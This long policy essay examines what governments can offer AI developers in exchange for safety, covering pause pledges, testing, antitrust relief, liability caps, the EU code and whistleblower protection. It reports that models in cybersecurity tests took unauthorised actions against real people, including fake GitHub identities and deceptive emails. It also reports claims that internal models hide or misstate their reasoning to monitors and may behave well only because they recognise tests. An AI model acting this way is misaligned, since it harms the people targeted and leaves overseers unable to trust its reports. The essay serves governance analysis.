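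Anthropic's promise to pause is a harder test, because keeping it could have been very expensive. In its 2023 safety policy, the company promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics later cited that decision in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

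A company's promise to pause alone is fragile because pausing lets rivals get ahead, as in Gan's model, and may do little to reduce the danger if they carry on. There is therefore a reasonable case for replacing it with a promise that depends on what competitors do. But a government that had relied on Anthropic's original promise would have lost it even though no agreement between them had been broken. Anthropic had made the commitment to itself and could change it by rewriting its policy.

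In the same month, Anthropic risked billions of dollars of revenue for some of its principles when it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It may have judged that those limits would achieve something even if other companies did not copy them, whereas a pause would not.

### What companies gain from government tests

A developer may welcome a government test because officials know things the company does not. A company's biologists can check whether a model helps with ordinary laboratory work, but they may not know which details a weapons programme struggled with. Government specialists with security clearance may know, but a private company cannot legally see much of that information. The June order allows officials to share the results of classified tests with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is dangerous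 without seeing the secret information behind that finding.

The order also provides for a clearinghouse in which industry and government find and fix software vulnerabilities together. Members might learn of weaknesses in their own systems before criminals do. Early access for trusted partners could also help a developer, since a bank or utility that has used a model to secure its network may later become a customer. Testing can reassure other customers too, which the smaller open-weight companies fear.

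The British government's AI Security Institute has shown that outside testers can discover serious problems. In July it found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests of two models, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintained real software.

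Nolan reports that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, and that researchers still do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets. The developers got valuable information from these tests, but strangers bore some of the harm. The institute is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier, so government testers evidently need supervision as much as companies do.

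Testers also need enough access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reported gaps that outside researchers found with deep access to the company's systems. An auditor who read only the company's own reports would be much less likely to find them. The December deadlines do not specify how much an auditor may see.

### Doubts about the American testing centre

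The United States has its own testing centre within the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It still had that name in June 2026, when Cooper and colleagues noted that it had recently expanded its testing agreements with developers. The current name presumably follows Trump's 29 September order that federal agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

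The centre's independence matters more than its name. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such an arrangement would not necessarily change any test result, and the White House has a legitimate interest in knowing quickly about a dangerous model.

But a company will share less with a tester if it thinks political staff may see the results and use them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives developers a reason to worry about that, and Emil Michael, who handled the dispute for the Pentagon, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Political pressure could also help a company. If the president wants an American model released before a Chinese one, a tester who answers to his staff may find it harder to recommend a delay. Companies and the public have more reason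 to trust a result if the tester was free to report the opposite.

The NSA's leading role raises a similar concern about openness. Representative Lori Trahan, who has sponsored a bill on frontier AI, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". But an intelligence agency probably understands hacking better than any civilian office, and it already has secure places to test models. The technical work could stay there while a civilian agency publishes the conclusions.

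### Whether developers gave up anything expensive

An optimist can conclude from these agreements that governments need not pay much for safety. Developers have strong reasons of their own to avoid accidents. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and the day before the White House lunch it halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Both companies gave up some business without a contract that paid them to do so. In the simple bargain, the cost of a precaution, g, can be close to zero or even negative once a company counts the accidents it avoids.

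A pessimist can reply that governments got only what companies found easy to give. The review shrank from 90 days to 30 before anyone signed. It comes when a model is nearly finished, and the order does not let officials block the release. The Joint Commitment partly repeats what companies were already doing and lets them choose the auditors and internal standards. The one well-known promise to pause did not last. The simple bargain predicts exactly this pattern when there is no payment and no fine, since a developer will then take only precautions that leave it no worse off.

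The pessimist's account fits the agreements better, though the optimist is right about some of what companies did on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model they judged too dangerous, but they decided when to do so and for how long. A government usually needs an agreement for cases where it is more worried than the company, and there is no public example of a developer accepting a long delay in such a case without pressure.

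Developers also made these agreements under some pressure. They had seen the export controls on Fable, and Congress was becoming more hostile. By early December, members had put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow officials to limit how fast models' capabilities grow, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months. A company that expects a law like this may offer audits in the hope of avoiding it. In that case, the government gets cooperation by holding off on legislation instead of spending money, and may find it harder to pass the law later.

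A government that paid developers to appoint auditors or form internal safety teams would mostly reward them for steps that six companies have already agreed to take by 31 December. It would achieve more by paying for auditors who do not depend on the companies, or by covering part of the cost of a joint delay by all the main developers.

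## Legal and material benefits offered in exchange for safety

If all the main developers slow down together, each loses much less than it would by waiting alone. But competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking American antitrust law, so in 2026 AI companies asked the government for permission instead of money. Governments can also offer other benefits, such as relief from local laws, protection from lawsuits and land for data centres.

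### An antitrust exemption for slowing down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts always treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement between AI developers to pause is hard to classify because they would be holding back products, as a cartel does, but to prevent accidents.

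A wrong guess could be expensive, because customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. If a one-month joint delay cost customers a hypothetical $500 million, the developers could owe $1.5 billion, six times what the delay itself would cost all three of them in the earlier example based on Gan's model.

Anthropic had already suggested a coordinated, verified pause when Felstead warned in June that antitrust law might prevent one (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive made the case for a pause at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that more capable agents would repeat the Hugging Face attack, and that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take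 over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. He said this agreement would need government support because parts of it were "legally challenging". Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its competitors did.

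The companies would get legal protection for a joint slowdown. In Amodei's version, they would owe the public both the slowdown and a way to check it. Under the invented figures used earlier, permission to coordinate would save a cautious developer about $1.5 billion for a one-month delay. That is far more than any known government contract pays, and it would cost taxpayers nothing.

The companies gained another argument on 21 September, when AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. The accusation does not prove that they had agreed to anything, but it shows that a developer's lawyers have real reason to worry.

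### The "moat-digging" reply

The Trump administration had praised competition between AI developers long before the companies asked for relief from it. In March Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned companies about sharing information and collaborating unlawfully.

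The companies nonetheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had explained the suspicion on 15 September. He said he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The regulations would create "barriers to entry", and the exemption would let the protected companies stop competing with one another.

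Critics outside the government agreed with him. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, so a slower race might suit it. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably to Amodei's essay. They would not have done so to protect Anthropic's lead, though they could have done so to keep out newcomers.

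Ferguson's argument is strongest against the combination he described, a slowdown agreed by the leading companies and regulation that holds back newcomers. A slowdown that binds only the companies that sign it would let others catch up, so by itself it would do little to protect the leaders. It also would not make anyone much safer for long. Any effective slowdown must therefore restrain newcomers too, which protects the leaders to some extent, and the government has to decide whether the extra safety is worth that protection.

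The terms of an exemption matter more than the motives behind it. Companies would find it hard to fix prices under an exemption that covered only the pace of training and release, expired after a year and required on-site evaluators. A broad exemption that let them decide what safety required would be much easier to abuse.

### What existing law already allows

Some lawyers think the companies do not need an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that they can do more joint safety work than the debate suggests, through existing channels that offer different degrees of protection and oversight (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

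In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published unattributed answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several recommended the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. An FTC advisory opinion works similarly.

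Such a letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the lawsuit that AP reported. The courts also may not accept safety as a defense. One of the Chamber's experts cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful. Developers who justified slowing down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

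The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. Existing law probably allows developers to compare testing methods or write technical standards together. A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats, and a draft federal AI bill would have extended it through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Agreeing to slow down is much riskier legally, and guidance alone may not be enough to protect developers who do it.

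Congress has shown more interest in the easier kind. In July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption for developers that share information about threats (Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill of this kind because uncertainty can deter even lawful cooperation. Earlier in the year, senators also secured a narrow exemption in a version of the annual defence bill (Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). None of these exemptions would have protected an agreement to slow down.

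A little-discussed alternative is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Officials would supervise the agreement and could end it, which would answer part of Ferguson's objection. But the administration would have to want a slowdown, and it has shown little sign of wanting one.

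By mid-November the companies had not won their exemption, and the Chamber's experts were still debating it. That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing. A legal speed limit would bind every developer, including newcomers, and companies could obey it without making an agreement with their competitors.

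### National rules instead of state laws

Preemption means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. It gives developers a single set of rules and protects them from future state laws on that subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to give developers ten years of preemption without asking for any safety measures in return. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

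The next major attempt was closer to a trade. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo two audits a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

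House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Many such groups want Congress to set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger companies. In exchange, developers would get uniform national standards in place of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it lapses if it is still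 pending when the new Congress meets in January.

Relief from current state laws is not worth much to the largest companies. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in that much in about ten minutes. Preemption is valuable to these companies mainly because it blocks stricter laws that states might pass later, which are the laws safety groups least want to lose. The public could therefore give up more than it gets, especially if the federal audits are lenient.

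The three-year limit in the June draft was its best feature, since Congress could have let the freeze expire if it was disappointed by the audits. But the freeze would have covered every developer, whether or not it passed its audits. A developer that cheated would have lost nothing unless Congress punished the whole industry.

### Protection from lawsuits

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, so it can reward a single careful developer. In 2025 the California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed one in a bill, SB 813. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in committee.

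Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower exchange that year in the RISE Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would protect developers from liability for a model's mistakes when professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use it to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical details of the model and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and keep both up to date. A developer that had been reckless would get no protection. The published information would help a doctor decide when to trust a model, but the bill would not require developers to test models or delay their release.

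Safe harbours are worth most to the most dangerous companies. Suppose a successful lawsuit would cost $1 billion. Protection for a given year would be worth $50 million to a careful developer with a 5% chance of facing one that year, and $300 million to a careless developer with a 30% chance. The careless company will try hardest to get certified, so the scheme works only if the certifier turns it away. Private certifiers who compete for customers may be reluctant to do that.

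Someone also has to pay for the benefit. A safe harbour costs the government nothing, but injured people bear their own losses unless the law gives them another source of compensation, as American nuclear law does.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s the United States wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but the companies feared that one accident could ruin them. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a worst-case accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Manufacturers warned that they would not take part without protection.

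Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. The government promised up to $500 million per accident on top of the operators' private insurance, and nobody could be made to pay beyond the combined total of $560 million, only 8% of the worst-case estimate. In return, operators had to buy all the insurance available. They still needed a licence from the commission, which could inspect their plants and shut them down. From 1966 they also had to give up most of their legal defences after a major accident, so that victims would not have to prove negligence.

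Congress later moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. Since 1975 operators have had to insure one another. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, spread over several years. With some 95 reactors, these contributions could total about $16 billion.

This arrangement gives each operator a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, whose findings can affect what operators pay for insurance. Fear of stricter regulation and of losing public support probably mattered at least as much as the shared cost.

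The Act has cost the Treasury very little so far. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal expenses after Three Mile Island, and taxpayers paid none of it. But a cap on liability is a hidden subsidy. Its value is the chance of a very large accident multiplied by the damage above the cap. If that damage were $100 billion and the annual chance per reactor were one in a million, the subsidy would be $100,000 per reactor a year. If the chance were one in ten thousand, it would be $10 million.

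Estimates of the subsidy vary widely because nobody knows the true odds of a reactor catastrophe. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor each year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected this to about $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated only $600,000 in 2008. The odds of a catastrophe caused by AI are far less certain, so officials who offered developers a liability cap would have almost no idea how large a subsidy they were giving.

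Critics object that the cap makes operators less careful and leaves victims undercompensated. A Japanese government estimate put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, more than eleven times what the American system could pay. They also note that Congress meant the Act to last ten years, while the industry established itself, but has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065.

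Defenders of the cap reply that unlimited liability would not help victims much, because no operator has $190 billion. Japan's law set no limit, but the operator of Fukushima could not pay, and the state had to rescue it. The American system at least makes compensation quick and sets money aside. Congress has also promised to consider further help if the damage from an accident exceeds the cap. This argument is stronger on compensation than on safety, because a company that could lose everything still has more to fear than one whose losses stop at a known figure, even if neither could pay the full bill.

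Licensing and inspection did more than the Act to make nuclear plants safe, but they were seriously flawed at first because the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that the commission favored promotion. An AI agency that both handed out benefits and judged safety would face the same conflict.

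A similar pool for AI would need much larger contributions from each company, because there are few frontier developers. Six companies would each have to promise about $2.7 billion to match the nuclear fund. They could probably afford it, and each would have a strong reason to watch the other five. But the government would have less to bargain with than it did in 1957. The nuclear companies would not build without a cap on their liability, whereas AI developers are already building. A cap would save them money without giving the public a technology it would otherwise lack.

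### Land, permits and computing power

Developers need enormous data centres, and the federal government owns land and controls many of the permits. On 14 January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites where companies could build data centres for frontier AI. A company would get a lease, faster permits and help connecting to the electricity grid. It would have to pay for construction, bring enough clean power, follow security rules and assess whether the models it developed there endangered national security.

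President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before anything had been built under it. His replacement order also promised federal land and quicker permits, and added the possibility of loans, grants and tax incentives. It covered data centres that use more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million. It did not require developers to test their models. The next day the Energy Department named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

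The benefit therefore survived the change of president without the safety condition. The government released companies from their promises to the public, which the companies had every reason to welcome, whereas economists worry about governments breaking their promises to companies. A condition in a signed lease or a statute would have been harder to remove than one in an executive order.

The government's bargaining power also weakens as construction goes on. Before a company has a permit, officials can ask for almost anything reasonable. Once the company has spent $10 billion on a building full of chips, officials could still threaten to end the lease, but few would close a site that employs local people and runs services their own agencies use. Officials would do better to approve a site in stages and ask for proof of security before each expansion.

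Public computing power is a weaker offer, because leading developers have far more of it than the government does. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, mostly helps academic researchers, and technology companies contribute to it. Cheaper computing for developers could also increase the danger, as Jensen and colleagues' model shows. Giving public computing power to independent auditors and safety researchers instead would avoid that risk and improve inspection.

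### The European code of practice

The European Union offers developers an easier way to obey a law that already binds them. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the strictest apply to the most capable models. Developers may choose to sign a code of practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, that explains how to meet these duties.

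The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to assess its models for severe risks, protect their weights, arrange outside evaluations in most cases and report serious incidents. It has to send a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

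In return, signers get more certainty and less paperwork. The European Commission said it would focus on whether they keep to the code. Other companies would have to show by their own means that they comply, and could expect more requests for information. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

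The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a developer with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If officials caught half of all violations, that fine would deter a company from skipping precautions that cost up to $750 million.

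That is enough to enforce testing and reporting, but it might not make a company wait a month while its competitors carry on. In the earlier example, that wait cost $1.6 billion. The power to keep a model out of the European market is a stronger threat. Most major developers signed a year before the Commission could fine them, so they probably had future penalties in mind as well as convenience. Meta's refusal shows that convenience alone did not persuade every developer.

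### Which benefits a government can safely offer

The table compares these benefits by whether the government can take them away from a developer that cheats, and whether they also help the developer build more dangerous models or gain power over the government.

| Benefit | Can the government withdraw it? | Does it make the developer stronger? |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust exemption | Yes, if it expires or officials supervise it | Yes, it protects the leaders from competition |
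| Preemption | Not from one developer, and before it expires only by a new law | Somewhat, by blocking stricter state laws |
| Safe harbour | Yes, by cancelling a certificate | Somewhat, and it helps careless developers most |
| Liability cap | With difficulty, once companies have invested | Yes, it removes the risk of ruin |
| Land and permits | Easily before construction, rarely after | Yes, it adds computing power |
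| EU code | Yes, by treating the company like any other | Very little |

The European code does best on both tests, but only because a law with fines backs it. Without that law, a company would gain almost nothing by signing. The United States has no such law for frontier models, so it can offer only benefits that are harder to withdraw or that strengthen the companies receiving them.

Land and permits are the weakest benefits to offer, because they speed up the AI race and give governments little leverage once the data centre is running. Governments could still offer them in exchange for good security at the site, which officials can inspect.

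The antitrust exemption is harder to judge. It could entrench a few companies, but it is the only benefit here that would directly make a joint delay easier, and governments have found delay the hardest thing to get. If officials wanted a slowdown, a short exemption covering only agreements on the pace of development, and open to inspection, would be worth trying. They could refuse to renew it if the companies kept racing, although by then the companies would have learned a good deal about one another's plans.

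## Where the comparison with Bismarck holds and where it fails

An antitrust exemption or a lease on federal land goes to the AI developer itself, whereas Bismarck gave the socialist party nothing, banned its organisations and offered insurance to the workers who voted for it. The two policies also differ in other ways, and some of the differences make a bargain with developers look more promising than the German record suggests.

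| | Bismarck's insurance | A safety bargain with a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Workers, including the party's voters | The company |
| What the government wants | Fewer socialist votes and calmer workers | Tests, audits, reports, security or delay |
| Who pays | Mostly workers and employers | Taxpayers, or people who lose legal protection |
| Can the recipient refuse? | No, apart from a choice of fund | Usually |
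| Can the government see the result? | In total, but not for any one worker | For each company, but only in part |
| Can the government stop the benefit? | Not for disloyalty | Often, if the terms allow it |
| Does the government need the rival's skills? | No | Yes |

### What the differences change

Bismarck's insurance went to voters, so it could succeed only by changing what many workers thought of the government. Kersting found that it won votes for the socialists instead, probably because workers credited them with reform. A developer has no voters, and its board can sign a well-paid contract whatever it thinks of the officials offering it. The electoral backfire is therefore weak evidence against paying companies for safety, although it is the best-measured result in the German case.

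The insurance was hardly a payment from the government, because the Reichstag had removed the subsidy. The empire didn't give workers a benefit at its own expense until 1889, so until then nobody could see how they would respond to one. Bismarck's disappointment with the workers' response may show only that people feel little gratitude for something they mostly pay for themselves. As a precedent, the insurance is closer to a law that makes AI developers pay into a common liability fund, as nuclear operators do, than to a government contract.

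Bismarck could measure his overall result from the vote count, but the ballot was secret, so he could not tell which workers had changed their minds. A government that bargains with six AI developers knows which company owes it an audit and can stop paying that company, but it may not be able to tell whether the audit was any good.

Even the developer may not know how safe its most capable models are. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). An official can confirm that a company ran a test, but the result means little if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. In the simple bargain, q would then be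 low, and an honest developer could not raise it by opening its files.

A German factory worker could choose a mutual aid fund or emigrate, but he could not refuse insurance, so nobody could infer his opinions from his membership. A developer's signature on a safety agreement is better evidence of its views, because the company could have refused.

Companies can also put pressure on a government by leaving. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites research on AI companies that withheld digital services from some places to push regulators into changing policy. It also lists moving work to another country among the ways companies avoid the law. But a threat to leave is hard to carry out, because a company cannot move a data centre and many of its staff and customers would stay behind.

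Bismarck could close the socialists' newspapers without losing anything the state used, but American agencies depend on AI developers' tools. When the Pentagon excluded Claude, it turned to other developers, so it could punish one company but not do without all of them. In October 2026 senators from both parties proposed more oversight of the commercial models the Pentagon already uses. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would tell the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. A buyer with few alternatives may find it easier to ask its suppliers for information than to demand that they change.

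The race between AI developers also has no parallel in the German case. A developer that slows down gives its competitors an advantage, and that alone could cause even a generous, well-inspected bargain with one company to fail. Germany had only one socialist party after 1875, so a socialist who became more cautious did not give an advantage to a rival socialist party.

Finally, Bismarck would have been glad to see the socialist party disappear, so a benefit that strengthened it was plainly a failure for him. American officials, however, want their country's developers to prosper, so a benefit that strengthens a developer may please them and still increase the danger, as cheaper computing power can in Jensen and colleagues' model.

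### Where the two cases are alike

Each bargain left out the most expensive demand. Bismarck adopted the part of the socialist programme that disturbed employers least and refused a shorter working day. The Joint Commitment provides for auditors and board committees but not for delay. In both cases, the people who would have paid for the omitted demand had influence over the terms. Bismarck listened to industrialists, and the chief executive of Meta wrote the first draft of the Joint Commitment.

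Distrust is also a problem in both cases. Bismarck's government offered workers insurance while its police were closing their clubs, and an American developer would be dealing with a government that tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors after a disagreement over terms. A developer that remembers this will want its benefits before it takes on obligations, and officials will want the reverse.

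The contest over credit may also carry over. If a developer helps write safety rules and then advertises that it meets them, the public may credit the company for any resulting improvement in safety. That reputation might make it easier for the company to resist a stricter law in Congress, though it would matter little for a single contract.

### Employees as the followers to win

The comparison becomes stronger if a government bypasses the leaders and deals directly with the people they depend on, as Bismarck did. Nobody seems to have made this argument in print, or to have compared Bismarck's insurance with AI bargains at all, so the argument still needs testing.

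A developer depends on its employees, customers and investors, and the employees look like the most promising group. According to Mills, many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

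The companies dispute this picture. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. But there is at least some evidence of a gap between leaders and followers. Bismarck hoped to find such a gap among the socialists and mostly did not.

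Money is unlikely to win over people who are already well paid. A government could instead offer them the freedom to warn officials without losing their jobs or their shares. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise not to criticise it, or else lose shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the promise would have covered even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms.

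One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign even though nearly $2 million was at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The following month, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the pressure to keep quiet. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

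The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close this gap by protecting employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the draft that would have frozen state AI laws, also had a section against retaliation.

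Under Grassley's bill, an employee who proved retaliation could get the job back and twice the lost pay. The bill resembles Bismarck's insurance more than a contract does, because the state would make the rule, employers would pay, and the benefit would go to people the leaders need.

Protecting employees would also improve inspection, because a researcher may know that the company skipped a test when an outside auditor does not. In the earlier example of $1 billion of safety work, the developer needed to have $10 billion at stake if the chance of catching a cheat was one in ten, but only $2 billion if it was one in two. If protected employees could improve the odds by close to that much, the law would be worth more than any known contract, at almost no public expense.

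California already protects some AI employees who report dangers, but narrowly. Sayidali and colleagues note that the state's 2025 law covers reports only when the risk is catastrophic, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Someone at OpenAI who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack might not have been protected. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of employees the law covers.

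*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports Grassley's bill but identifies several gaps in it. An employee would have to show that a danger existed and that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it, so the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill does not stop an employer from retaliating through an employee's immigration status. It also leaves out people who test a developer's models while working for another organisation. They may be the first to notice that a company has reported only its good results, and the Joint Commitment relies on outsiders like them.

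The treatment of shares may matter most. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and is due to receive $2 million in shares within the year. The company fires her for making a report, and she wins her case a year later. Double back pay would bring her $1 million, but if the court did not restore the shares, she would be $1.5 million worse off than if she had kept quiet. Gitau and colleagues call the case law on such shares unsettled and want the bill to cover them explicitly.

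Many employees may also not want a government to win them over. Their shares gain value if the company wins the race. Some may think their employer is the most careful competitor and would become less careful if they left or embarrassed it. Axios spoke to only a few dozen people about companies that employ thousands, and people willing to talk to a reporter may not hold typical views. A researcher could welcome legal protection and still go on building the model, just as German workers accepted the insurance and went on voting socialist.

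This objection weakens the comparison with Bismarck more than it weakens the case for the bill. Bismarck needed workers to change their loyalties, but whistleblower protection works if a few people who already have doubts pass on what they know.

Even those few may hesitate to report problems. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former employees, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal. Such consequences are hard to prove in court, and the reason for a dismissal often is too. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objection played no part in its decision and gave another reason, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues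 suggest that courts should presume retaliation when a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise.

Developers differ in how they treat whistleblowing efforts. Some have embraced legal protection and published their policies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helped produce Gitau and colleagues' analysis, told Transformer that another company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign among the company's staff.

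Customers are harder to use against a developer's management, because they care mainly about failures that hurt them.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic is now a listed company, so an employee who thought it had misled investors about safety might already have some federal protection.

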